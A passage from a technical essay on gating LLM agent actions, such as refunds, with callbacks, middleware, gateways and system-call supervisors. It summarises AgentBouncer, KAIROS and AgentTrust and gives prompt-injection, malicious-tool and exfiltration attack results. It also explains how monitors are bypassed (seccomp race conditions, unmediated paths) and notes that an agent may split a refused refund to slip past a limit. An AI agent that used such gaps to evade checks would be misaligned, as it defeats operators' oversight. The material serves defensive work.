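AgenticRV can allow, log, block or replace a held operation, but it can only observe most of what happens in a LangGraph agent. If the shop's developer writes a graph node that pays refunds directly, AgenticRV can record that the node started and finished but can't stop it. The developer can fix this by moving the payment into a guarded tool.

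AgenticRV follows this recommendation by attaching a callback handler to the graph for observation and blocking operations at the wrapped boundaries. Ferrando writes that a passive callback can't retroactively block the operation that produced it. That limit doesn't apply to a handler like `RefundGate` with `raise_error` on.

### When blocking provably prevents harm

Ferrando also proved that a gate prevents every unsafe effect if four conditions hold. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, *x* the effect waiting for a decision, and *L* the set of safe sequences. For the shop, *L* could contain every sequence in which a manager's approval comes before each refund above $200. The empty sequence is in *L*, and cutting a safe sequence short always leaves a safe sequence. The gate has to judge whether *ux*, the old sequence with the new effect added, is in *L*. The conditions are:

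1. Every effect passes through an installed gate.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate judges *x* against the effects that have really completed.
3. A mandatory gate, which answers before the effect can happen, rejects every *x* that would take the sequence outside *L*.
4. A rejection or a failed check blocks the effect, and the software carries out the block correctly.

The proof is by induction. At the start nothing has happened, and the empty sequence is in *L*. Now suppose that *u* is in *L*. If the gate blocks *x*, the sequence is still *u*, which is safe. If *x* goes ahead, *ux* is in *L* by conditions 3 and 4. Every step therefore keeps the sequence safe, and by condition 1 no effect happens in any other way.

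The conditions are most useful as a checklist. `RefundGate` with `raise_error` off fails condition 4. An agent whose `run_python` tool can reach the payment provider fails condition 1. A daily limit on refunds fails condition 2 if two requests can run at once. A check that compared the wrong field with $200 would fail condition 3.

Condition 1 matches Anderson's requirement that the check always runs, but none of the four conditions includes his requirement that nobody can tamper with it. Ferrando assumes that the connecting code, the monitors and the policy are all correct, and he notes that AgenticRV doesn't isolate malicious Python code in the same process. The proof covers only allowing and blocking. If a manager uses `edit` to change a $500 refund to $450, the new refund needs its own check.

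A related difficulty is how a gate should treat its own refusals. Suppose the shop wrote the rule as "the agent never requests an unapproved refund above $200". One unapproved $500 request breaks that rule permanently, even if the gate blocks it, so a monitor that blocks after any violation would also refuse a legitimate $20 refund later in the run. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal would be worse, since it could erase the record of a genuine approval or its withdrawal. Ferrando separates attempts from effects. The gate checks whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened, while the audit record keeps the refused attempt.

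### A test with two monitors

Ferrando tested AgenticRV on a LangGraph workflow for responding to computer incidents, in which an agent can repair a system and send a report outside the company. One monitor used Reelay, a tool for checking rules about the order and timing of events. It allowed a repair only if there had been an approval within the last six steps and a backup checkpoint within the last three, and it blocked reports that the application had labelled secret. The other monitor was ordinary code that checked only reports, comparing the destination with an approved list and searching the text for a fixed string that stood in for a leaked key.

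The test had seven paths. One was entirely safe, and the others included a missing approval, an approval that was too old, an unapproved destination and a secret report that the application had wrongly labelled as harmless. Two paths continued with an acceptable report after a refusal, to check that the gate would let it through. Ferrando ran every path with no monitor, with each monitor alone and with both. Each configuration involved 34 tool decisions, 6 unsafe and 28 safe.

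All 6 unsafe requests went ahead with no monitor, 2 with either monitor alone, and none with both. No configuration blocked a safe request. Reelay missed the unapproved destination and the mislabelled secret because it never received the report's text or destination. The report monitor missed both approval problems because it had no record of earlier events. Similarly, in the shop, a $200 limit can be checked from one call's arguments, but a rule that a manager must have approved the refund within the past hour depends on earlier events.

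A script, rather than a language model, chose all the actions in this test. Ferrando also wrote both the rules and the cases that broke them, so the fall from 6 to 0 is evidence that two different monitors can share one gate and that the gate blocks correctly. It doesn't estimate how many harmful actions the system would stop in production. He also ran four scenarios in which a small Llama model chose the actions. The gate blocked what it should have in each, but he describes these as single illustrations. Nobody tried to get around the monitors in either test.

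The delays were small. On an Apple M3 Pro laptop chip, a one-node graph took 0.22 milliseconds alone, 0.92 with AgenticRV attached and 1.33 with one monitor. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. The graph's time rose by almost 500%, but only because the graph does hardly anything. These monitors ran in the same process and returned an answer immediately. The timing excluded Reelay, network delays and simultaneous requests, so a real monitor could take much longer.

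### What observation is still good for

A shop that moves its gate into middleware can still use its callback handler, for example to check that the gate works. LangChain fires `on_tool_start` when the tool itself runs, which in this design happens only after the middleware allows the call. If the event fires for a $500 refund with no matching approval, either the gate failed or something bypassed it, and the handler can alert an engineer immediately. A refund that the middleware refuses produces no `on_tool_start` event, so `refund_gate` should record each refusal itself.

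Recorded runs also let a team test a rule before enforcing it. AgenticRV can replay a recorded trace through a monitor without repeating the actions. The shop could apply a $150 limit to last month's refunds and count how many more requests would have gone to a manager. An analyst can also look for patterns over several days, such as a customer who keeps asking for refunds of $199. Discovering a mistake afterwards may be enough if it is a bad refund and the shop can recover the money, but it helps little if the agent has already posted a customer list in public.

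A callback record can leave out part of what an agent did. ZenML makes Kitaru, a session recorder that uses LangGraph's callbacks, and tells customers that ordinary Python calls and direct calls to a model provider's software don't appear as separate steps if they emit no callback. Kitaru also limits the size of the copies it keeps of a run's input and output, so an investigator may not find the full text of a long complaint.

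For some agents, keeping records will be a legal duty. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let the provider and the organisation using the system monitor how it works. Other articles require both to keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but its hiring agent could be.

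These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 12 requires events to be recorded, not blocked, so a callback handler can meet much of the requirement. A failed log write stops the agent if `raise_error` is on and leaves a gap in the record if it is off. A company with a legal duty to keep records may prefer that the agent stop. It could usually avoid the choice by having the handler write to a local queue first and send the records to the log server later.

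## The case for enforcement outside the agent's process

Callbacks and middleware check the name and arguments of a tool call, which don't show everything the tool's code will do. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that an attacker offers to a coding agent for checking patches. The tool checks the patch as advertised, but it also deletes a sensitive system file, which the model never asked it to do. The call and its result both look harmless, so a check that reads only those would miss the deletion.

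The shop faces the same problem with `run_python`. Middleware could read the source code the model wrote, but it is hard to predict from source code what a program will do, particularly if it downloads more code or starts another program. People who favour external enforcement would rather check what the code does, such as which files it opens and which connections it makes.

Proponents of enforcement outside the agent's process also want to keep the check where the agent's code can't alter it. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, criticizes what appears to be Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for running its policy engine in the same process as the agents, where their code could alter it.

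A developer can put an external check between the agent and the model, in front of the tools, or between the tools' code and the operating system.

### A proxy between the agent and the model

An agent usually reaches its model over a network, so a developer can route that traffic through a proxy, a separate program that forwards requests and replies. The proxy receives the model's reply, as a callback handler does at `on_llm_end`, but it can also edit the reply before the agent gets it. If the proxy removes a $500 `issue_refund` call, the tools node has nothing to run, whatever the value of `raise_error`.

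*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents a proxy of this kind called AgentWarden and tests it mainly with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The proxy first applies fixed rules, which take about 0.1 milliseconds and block every call to certain tools, such as the one that runs shell commands. A small language model then judges most of the remaining calls, which takes about 800 milliseconds. The proxy removes any blocked call from the reply and tells the agent it blocked the operation.

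In a run of 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked all 70 calls to the shell tool and all 8 attempts to start more agents. It also blocked about 22 harmless file operations. Sidik and Rokach report that the system neutralised 92 of the 100 adversarial tasks, but the agent's own model refused 54 of those and the proxy blocked the other 38.

AgentWarden did much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails, files and other data an agent reads. Over 949 cases, the attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. AgentWarden doesn't screen the text tools return, and an agent that follows planted instructions can do a lot of harm with tools the rules allow. In the shop, a ban on `run_python` wouldn't stop a $150 refund to the wrong customer. The proxy would need a rule about refunds, just as middleware does.

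A proxy also can't monitor what happens after the agent receives the tool call. A malicious package can act without calling the model, in which case no request passes through the proxy. The agent could also contact the model provider directly, but the shop can prevent this by storing the provider's API key only in the proxy.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate program through which an agent reaches its tools or the services behind them. The shop could give a gateway its payment credentials and have it offer a single operation, refunding an order. `issue_refund` would then send only the order number and the amount to the gateway. The gateway would compare the amount with $200, look up the manager's approval if necessary, and pay the customer or refuse.

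Code in `run_python` could also call the gateway, but the gateway would apply the same check, and the code couldn't pay a refund directly because it wouldn't have the credentials. The gateway is a good place to enforce the refund policy because it still receives an order and an amount and can apply the rule to them.

Tools that use MCP suit this design because the agent already reaches them through a separate server. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway in the kernel of Anima OS, an operating system for agents. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach tools only through a wrapper function that always runs a governance check first.

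A gateway protects only the paths that go through it. A July 2026 test on Anima OS listed 59 synchronous paths from agents to the system and counted 43 as mediated. The other 16 aren't necessarily dangerous, but an operator would want to know what each can reach. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents harm applies only if every effect passes through a gate.

The gateway also checks only the request to a tool, not what the tool does with it. If the patch-checking tool ran on its own server, the gateway would pass along a reasonable request to check a patch, and the server would then delete the file.

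### Mediation of system calls

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. Python code normally needs system calls to do these things, regardless of who wrote it. A check at this level can therefore cover `run_python`, a malicious package and an ordinary tool, without relying on their code to invoke it.

Linux has a mechanism for this called seccomp. The Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes how one process can supervise another:

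1. The supervised process installs a filter that picks out certain system calls.
2. When the process makes one of these calls, the kernel suspends the calling thread before it executes the call.
3. The kernel notifies the supervisor, which can read the type of call and its arguments.
4. The supervisor either makes the call return an error or tells the kernel to execute it.

A supervisor outside the agent's process pauses the action itself, but at a very low level. When the shop's code contacts the payment provider, the supervisor receives a request to connect to an IP address, and encryption hides the refund amount. The usual remedy is to force all outgoing traffic through a network proxy that decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again.

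The table compares what each check receives when the agent pays a refund with `issue_refund` and when code in `run_python` tries to pay one.

| Check | `issue_refund` for $500 | Code in `run_python` that tries to pay $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Middleware | The order and the amount | The source code |
| Proxy between agent and model | The order and the amount | The source code |
| Gateway with the only credentials | The order and the amount | The order and the amount, because direct payment fails |
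| System calls alone | A connection to an address | A connection to an address |
| System calls and a network proxy | The web address and content of the request | The web address and content of the request |

### Watching the kernel without blocking

Some tools use the same vantage point only to observe. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux technology for running small, verified programs inside the kernel when chosen events happen. It copies the agent's exchanges with the model from the encryption library, where the text is still readable, and records kernel events such as programs starting, files opening and connections being made.

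AgentSight then tries to match each model reply with the events it caused. It checks whether the event's process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether the event contains a file name or command from the reply. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

In one test, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model gave the record a high-confidence attack score. A single case can't establish a detection rate. AgentSight's overhead averaged 2.9% over three coding tasks.

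By the time the second model finished its analysis, though, the file had already left the machine. AgentSight runs the model in the background to avoid slowing the agent, and doesn't hold events while it waits for the result. The operator gets an alert and can still revoke credentials or clean up.

Kernel-level monitoring can fill gaps in a callback record. *Agent-Warden* (2026), an eBPF project unrelated to the AgentWarden proxy, notes that an application's trace may omit operations by generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes. A team could compare the two records to find actions its callback handler misses.

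### How AgentBouncer decides on a system call

AgentBouncer is a defence for coding agents, which run shell commands, edit files and install software with few restrictions. It combines system-call mediation with a language model as judge.

Joos and Pradel assume that the user's task is legitimate, that the agent program comes from a trustworthy vendor and runs unmodified, and that the kernel, the installed system programs and the model provider can be trusted. They also assume that the agent's model isn't malicious but can make mistakes or follow planted instructions. An attacker may control some of the text the agent reads, supply extra tools, plant scripts on the machine or tamper with the code repository.

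AgentBouncer's implementation runs tools in a container separate from both the agent and AgentBouncer, so a hostile tool can't switch AgentBouncer off. A typical LangChain tool is a Python function inside the agent's process, which AgentBouncer assumes is trustworthy. The shop would therefore have to move `run_python` and any third-party tools into a container first.

When a tool makes a system call that the filter picks out, AgentBouncer turns it into an access request, which consists of an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the tool wants to read or write. It then goes through four steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

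1. If the judge has already ruled on the same request during this run, AgentBouncer repeats that ruling.
2. If a fixed list covers the request, AgentBouncer follows the list. The default list has 60 entries, all of which allow routine operations such as running the system's own programs.
3. If the judge has already approved a whole folder or group of web addresses that includes the resource, AgentBouncer allows the request.
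4. Otherwise, the judge decides.

The judge receives the user's task, the access request, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for that call. It considers whether the request is necessary for the task and safe. It should refuse an unsafe request however useful it looks, and allow a safe request that is clearly necessary. In between, the less necessary a request seems, the more certain the judge must be that it is safe. For example, it should let an agent edit a shell's start-up file if the user asked for a change to the shell's settings, but not if the user asked for a documentation update.

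A refused system call fails with a permission error, and the rest of the tool keeps running. AgentBouncer adds a note about the refusal to the tool's output to show the model why something failed. Network requests go through a proxy, which gives the judge the full web address and, for web requests, the content.

The first three steps are essential because even simple commands make thousands of system calls. On average, a task without an attack needed 28,167 decisions, and the judge made 7.8 of them. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every decision to the judge would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task.

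### A test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel started from RedCode-Exec, an existing collection of risky code. They chose 17 categories of attack, such as stealing data and damaging system files, and five variations of each, which gave them 85 goals. They then delivered each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks:

- **Prompt injection:** text in the task description told the agent to run a harmful command.
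- **Malicious tool:** an extra tool did its advertised job and also carried out the attack.
- **Poisoned environment:** a harmful script was already on the machine, and text in the task told the agent to run it.
- **Poisoned repository:** the attack started when the agent ran the project's tests or imported its code.

In each case, the agent was also working on a real software problem from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with hidden tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent's model and the judge. The researchers counted an attack as successful if they found its effect, such as a changed file or data arriving at their test server.

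AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of the 340 attacks from 99.41% without a defence to 10.59%, or 36 attacks. On 85 tasks without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without supervision. The difference is little more than one task, so AgentBouncer probably didn't improve the agent's performance, but it didn't noticeably reduce it either. AgentBouncer issued at least one refusal during 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result, because many programs can handle a permission error.

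AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task that involved no attack. The added cost is small, but the tasks took only about a minute unsupervised, so supervision made them 79% longer. A customer waiting in a chat window would probably mind the delay, though a developer who leaves an agent to fix a bug may not.

The researchers tested six alternatives, including an unsupervised agent. The table gives the attack success rate across all 340 attacks, and the other two figures cover the 85 tasks without an attack.

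| Defence | What it judges | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | n/a |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The initial prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | n/a |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a safety model | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
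| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

LlamaGuard-Prompt, Drift, AgentSpec and LlamaGuard-Tool all work from the prompt, the tool calls or both, which is roughly what a callback or middleware receives. Their weakness was clearest with the malicious tool, which succeeded every time against Drift and LlamaGuard-Prompt and in 89.41% of cases against AgentSpec, compared with 7.06% against AgentBouncer. LlamaGuard-Tool limited the success rate to 12.94%, but it refused so many harmless calls that the agent could hardly work.

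This is good evidence that a check on tool calls can't reliably stop harm hidden inside a tool, but weaker evidence about attacks visible in the call. AgentSpec's fixed rules let through 5.88% of plain prompt injection attacks, while AgentBouncer let through 12.94%. AgentSpec had an advantage because its rules were written for RedCode-Exec. Still, the shop's $200 limit is also a fixed rule about something visible in the call, and moving it to the level of system calls would gain little.

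AgentSentinel watches system events much as AgentSight does, but it can also kill the process responsible. In 24 attacks, it killed the process after the full damage had occurred, and another 37 attacks had a partial effect.

Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer were only one step of a larger attack, such as reading a potentially sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In another category, the judge's input identified the file a tool would change but not what the tool would write there, and 5 of 20 attacks succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest including the new content in the input.

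The test used only one coding agent, and nobody rewrote the attacks after AgentBouncer blocked them, as a determined attacker would. The SWE-bench tasks were probably also in the models' training data, which could inflate the number of tasks solved, though it should do so for every defence.

### Objections and replies

#### System calls don't describe a refund

A system call doesn't include the order, the customer or the manager's approval. Even with a network proxy, the judge receives a web request in the payment provider's format, which might give the amount in cents and identify the order by a code. The judge would have to work out that the request is a refund above $200 and then find out whether a manager had approved it. Zheng and colleagues call this separation between an agent's intentions and its low-level actions the semantic gap.

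AgentBouncer narrows the gap by giving its judge the task and the tool call, but the judge still doesn't have the shop's approval records. A better answer is to have a gateway enforce the refund policy, since it receives the order and the amount, and to use system-call mediation to stop `run_python` from reading credentials or contacting unknown servers. The system-call rules then don't need to cover refunds.

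#### AgentBouncer depends on the agent loop

AgentBouncer relies on the agent's code to report which tool is running, when it starts and ends, and the model's reason for calling it. In LangChain, a developer might well send these reports from `on_tool_start` and `on_tool_end`, in which case the external gate would depend on callbacks for its context.

A late or missing report could lead the judge to compare a system call with the wrong tool call. This happened to AgentSentinel in the tests without attacks, where 29 of its 36 false alarms came from outdated information about the current tool. The published AgentBouncer loop runs tools one at a time, but a LangChain agent can run several at once. The shop would have to run tools one at a time or find another way to match each system call to its tool.

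*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence by running the whole agent inside a lightweight virtual machine. The agent needs no changes and does not report its own actions. Its file changes and network requests have to cross the machine's boundary, where KAIROS checks them, and a request looks the same whether it came from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote.

KAIROS can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. If it defers a file change, the agent continues with a private copy of the file until KAIROS reaches a decision. For example, an agent might follow a web guide and install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many such scripts are harmless. KAIROS can hold the change, let the script run inside the virtual machine, and discard the change if the script tries to send a private key to a stranger.

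Deferring a refund is harder. KAIROS can hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply, but it doesn't hold the agent's messages to the customer, so the agent might say that the money is on its way before a manager has decided. The shop would do better to make the agent wait for the provider's real reply.

#### The judge is also a language model

An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the judge. AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from its judge, but the judge still reads the task and the agent's reasons, and planted text can influence both. The two kinds of attack that put text in the task succeeded in 14.12% of cases, compared with 7.06% for the other two, although most of the successes involved actions that weren't clearly harmful.

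Removing the model would solve this problem but would also block some requests the agent needs to make. When Joos and Pradel refused every request that the fixed list didn't cover, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. It couldn't save changes to the code it was supposed to fix. The requests a coding agent needs to make are hard to list in advance, but a refund agent's are much easier, so the shop could rely on fixed rules for far more of its decisions.

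KAIROS limits what a misled judge model can do. The operator writes a policy that names trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. This policy settles most cases, and the judge decides only those that KAIROS defers. On AgentDojo, KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% with no defence. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse everything the policy didn't clearly allow, the agent completed only 42.7%, with no measurable improvement in security. They also tested an attacker who rewrote the injections to get past KAIROS, and report that KAIROS kept its advantage over the other defences.

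These figures aren't comparable with AgentWarden's on the same benchmark, because the undefended agents started from very different rates. Hempel and colleagues can guarantee that nothing leaves without a decision, even if the agent is fully hostile, provided the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly. They can only measure whether the decisions are right, which depends on the policy, the judge, and the agent not deliberately disguising where its data came from.

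#### The boundary can have holes

AgentBouncer uses seccomp to pass system calls to its own process. But the Linux manual warns that this mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions", because a hostile program may be able to change a call's arguments after the supervisor approves them and before the kernel acts on them. Joos and Pradel don't discuss this race condition. The manual advises letting a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism would block an unsafe version of it. For the shop, this means strict file permissions and network limits on the container, so that the supervisor isn't the only barrier.

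External containment also fails through simple mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration had left supposedly sealed test environments with live internet access. Checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The shop can run a similar check before each release by having `run_python` request a harmless outside page and stopping the release if the page loads.

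## Does a failed or late check stop the action?

The three views of where to enforce the refund policy differ first on what happens when a check refuses a call or gives no usable answer. A check can refuse a $500 refund, crash while reading the amount, take too long, or answer after the refund function has started. The table shows the default result in each case. In the table, the gateway holds the shop's only payment credentials.

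| Case | Callback | Middleware | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check refuses | The tool runs unless `raise_error` is on | The tool doesn't run | No payment |
| The check crashes | The tool runs unless `raise_error` is on | The tool doesn't run | No payment, unless the gateway's code ignores the error |
| The check doesn't answer | The tool waits | The tool waits | The payment waits, but the agent may give up first |
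| The answer comes after the tool starts | Normal in LangChain.js, but not with an ordinary Python handler | Only if the developer's code runs the tool too early | Only if the gateway pays before it has the answer |

If the whole gateway goes down, `issue_refund` gets a connection error and nobody is paid.

### When a check takes too long

LangChain 0.3 sets no time limit on callback handlers. If `RefundGate` requested a decision from a policy service and never got a reply, the refund would wait indefinitely. A timeout on the request would end the wait, but timeouts usually raise an exception, and with `raise_error` off, that exception would not stop the refund from being paid.

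In middleware, the same timeout can lead to a refusal:

```python
class TimedRefundGate(AgentMiddleware):
    async def awrap_tool_call(self, request, run_tool):
        try:
            async with asyncio.timeout(2):    # covers the check only
                allowed = await policy.check(request.tool_call)
        except Exception:
            allowed = False
        if allowed is not True:
            return refusal(request)           # a ToolMessage with an error status
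        return await run_tool(request)
```

The test `allowed is not True` guards against two easy mistakes. If the policy service returns the text "deny", Python counts it as true, as it does any non-empty text. If the developer forgets `await`, `allowed` holds a coroutine, which also counts as true. A plain `if allowed:` would pay the refund in both cases.

The timeout doesn't cover `run_tool`, because interrupting a payment halfway leaves the shop unsure whether the customer got the money. A gateway can create the same uncertainty. If the agent waits 10 seconds for the gateway, but the gateway waits up to 15 seconds for its policy check, the agent may report a failure just before the gateway pays. The gateway's time limit should be shorter than the agent's, and the gateway should reject a second refund on an order until the outcome of the first is known.

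### Background callbacks in LangChain.js

In the JavaScript edition, a callback can be too late even when nothing has gone wrong. LangChain's *How to await callbacks in serverless environments* explains that callbacks have run in the background since version 0.3.0 of the core library, so the program doesn't wait for them. In its example, which uses a handler that takes two seconds, the main call returns after 1 millisecond by default and after 2,002 milliseconds when the program waits.

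Suppose the shop's handler takes 300 milliseconds to get a decision from a policy service. LangChain.js can start `issue_refund` in the meantime, so a refusal may arrive after the payment provider has sent the $500.

Setting the environment variable `LANGCHAIN_CALLBACKS_BACKGROUND` to `"false"` makes the program wait for callbacks to finish. This isn't enough for a gate, because `raiseError`, the JavaScript name for `raise_error`, defaults to false in LangChain's *BaseCallbackHandler*. The program could wait for a refusal and then continue anyway. The shop should also set `raiseError` to true and test the two settings together.

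The environment variable also makes the program wait for slow loggers. Each handler has its own `awaitHandlers` property, which might let the program wait for the gate alone. But the corresponding option in LangChain's *BaseCallbackHandlerInput* is named `_awaitHandler`, and a leading underscore often marks an internal option that may change without notice. Putting the gate in middleware avoids the problem.

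LangChain also offers `awaitAllCallbacks`, which waits for all queued callbacks to finish. A program usually calls it after the run, when the refund has already gone out. It is still useful for record-keeping in serverless environments, where the host may shut the program down as soon as it returns a response, before it finishes writing a log entry.

LangChain's *How to make callbacks run in the background*, written for an earlier version, describes callbacks as blocking by default, the opposite of the current behavior. A team that relied on the old default to hold an action until a check finished could have lost that protection by upgrading, without changing its own code.

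### What the agent does after a refusal

Stopping the tool doesn't determine what the agent does next. An exception from a callback normally ends the run, which prevents the agent from trying again but also leaves any other work the customer asked for unfinished.

If middleware returns an error to the model instead, the run continues, and the model may try to finish the job another way, such as splitting the $500 into three smaller refunds. The error message should state that a manager has to approve the full amount. Since the model may split the refund anyway, the shop also needs a limit on the customer's total refunds.

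The program may also retry the call automatically. Developers often add retry code for network failures, and if it catches every exception, it will treat a refusal as a temporary fault. Retries only waste time when the gate applies a fixed $200 limit, but they are dangerous when a language model judges each request, because it may approve a refund it has just refused. If the model approves a bad refund one time in ten, and its errors are independent, three attempts raise the chance of at least one approval from 10% to 27%. The retry code should therefore exclude the gate's own exception class.

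### Two $150 refunds at once

Even a check that is always correct and on time can let refunds exceed a limit. Suppose the shop limits each customer to $200 in refunds per day, and a customer with no refunds so far asks for $150 on each of two orders. The model's reply contains both refund calls, and the agent runs them in parallel.

| Step | First refund | Second refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads today's total: $0 | |
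| 2 | | Reads today's total: $0 |
| 3 | $0 + $150 is within $200, so the check allows it | |
| 4 | | $0 + $150 is within $200, so the check allows it |
| 5 | Pays $150 | |
| 6 | | Pays $150, for a total of $300 |

Each decision was right for the total it used, but that total was out of date by the time the money moved. Running tools one at a time would fix this within a single agent, but not when a customer has two chat windows open.

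The remedy is to check the total and add to it in one atomic step, meaning that no other request can act between the two parts. A database can do this with a single statement:

```sql
UPDATE refund_totals
   SET total = total + 150
 WHERE customer_id = 42
   AND day = CURRENT_DATE
   AND total + 150 <= 200;
```

The gate releases the refund only if the database reports that the update changed a row. When two of these updates arrive together, a database such as PostgreSQL makes the second wait for the first, then checks the second update's condition against the new total. Since $150 + $150 is more than $200, the second update changes no row, and the gate blocks that refund.

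The total now includes money the shop has reserved but not yet paid. If the provider rejects the payment, the gate should subtract the $150. If the provider doesn't answer, the $150 should stay in the total until the shop finds out what happened. Ferrando's proof requires decisions and effects to happen one at a time. The reservation achieves much the same thing for this limit by counting refunds still in progress.

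A callback can run the same update, but it has to reserve the money in `on_tool_start` and settle it in `on_tool_end` or `on_tool_error`, matching the events by `run_id`. Middleware runs before and after the tool, so it can reserve and settle the money in one function. A gateway is better still if several agents pay refunds, because they all share its check.

### Fail-open or fail-closed

If a gate fails closed, the agent can't act when the check is down. A policy service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, during which the shop's agent couldn't pay any refunds. This is a serious drawback, so a team might choose to fail open, especially if its check breaks more often than anyone attacks it.

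For refunds, though, blocking payments during an outage does less harm than letting them through unchecked. A customer who waits 43 minutes for a refund is annoyed, but an employee can pay urgent ones by hand. If the gate fails open, refunds have no limit for 43 minutes, and the shop may never recover $5,000 paid to a fraudster. Outages can also be deliberate, since an attacker has a reason to slow the check if the agent pays whenever it is slow.

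The case for letting an action proceed when its check fails is stronger for tools where doing nothing causes harm. An agent that responds to computer intrusions may need to disconnect an infected server immediately, and blocking that action because a policy service is down could let the intruder reach other machines. The team could approve a short list of emergency actions in advance and let the agent take them during an outage, with an alert to an engineer.

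The shop can also reduce the conflict by relying less on remote services. The gate can compare an amount with $200 without calling one. During an outage, the shop could keep paying small refunds under the fixed limits and send the rest to a manager.

### How AgentTrust handles a missing judge

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source gate that combines fixed rules with an optional language-model judge. The gate gives each proposed action one of four verdicts: ALLOW, WARN, BLOCK or REVIEW. Only ALLOW and WARN permit the action. REVIEW passes the decision to a person or a second policy.

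AgentTrust returns a verdict of REVIEW if the judge has no API key, times out, returns an HTTP error or sends a reply that AgentTrust can't parse. An unexpected error in AgentTrust's own code also produces REVIEW. This is fail-closed only if the program that receives the verdict doesn't run the tool on REVIEW. Code that refuses only on BLOCK would still run the tool after a failed check. Running the tool only on ALLOW or WARN is safer.

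AgentTrust is more permissive, and by default returns ALLOW when no rule matches an action and it finds no sign of risk. Yang chose this default deliberately, but operators can change it to REVIEW. The shop should use REVIEW for any tool that moves money, because AgentTrust's rules mostly cover shell commands, files and credentials, and none is likely to match a $500 refund.

Yang also measured what the judge adds. In one configuration, the judge gave a second opinion on every action the rules didn't block, and AgentTrust followed the more severe verdict.

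| Measure | Rules only | Rules and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions allowed, 300 scenarios | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Safe actions not simply allowed, 300 scenarios | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, 630 scenarios | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Safe actions not simply allowed, 630 scenarios | 2.1% | 4.8% |

As a rough estimate based on the smaller set, falling back to fixed rules when the judge is down would raise the share of dangerous actions allowed from 0.8% to 5.4%. That might be acceptable for a developer's test machine but not for a production database. The real figure could be higher, because Yang wrote both the rules and the labels, and added rules after the larger set exposed gaps.

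With the fallback to REVIEW, an outage in this configuration would send every action that the rules don't block to a reviewer, who might start approving actions without reading them. AgentTrust's standard design consults the judge only when the rules are inconclusive, so an outage would delay far fewer actions.

### Flags that advise and flags that halt

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, preprint, September 2026) measured how much difference it makes when a program acts on a warning. The study used agents that write a plan, ask a model to criticise it and then revise it. The attacker inserted a harmful step into the plan and put it back after every revision. In one setting, the program logged the critic's safety flags and carried on. In the other, the program used the same critic but ended the run if it raised any flag.

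| Test | Runs | Attack success, flags only logged | Attack success, flags end the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled set, including open-weight models | 397 | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Larger set of 200 tasks | 11,414 | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| Tasks from AgentDojo | 2,409 | 56.2% | 15.4% |
| Simulated LangChain agent | 150 per setting | 83% | 31% |

False alarms were rare. With halting on, the program stopped 4 of 250 harmless runs, each time because the critic flagged cautious wording in the plan, such as an instruction to verify the user's permission.

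Wang explains the effect with two probabilities: *p_d*, the chance that the critic flags the harmful step, and *p_e*, the chance that the program halts after a flag. If the attack would otherwise succeed and the critic checks once, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − *p_d* × *p_e*. When *p_e* is zero, a better critic makes no difference. This is true of a callback with `raise_error` off, even if it detects every bad refund.

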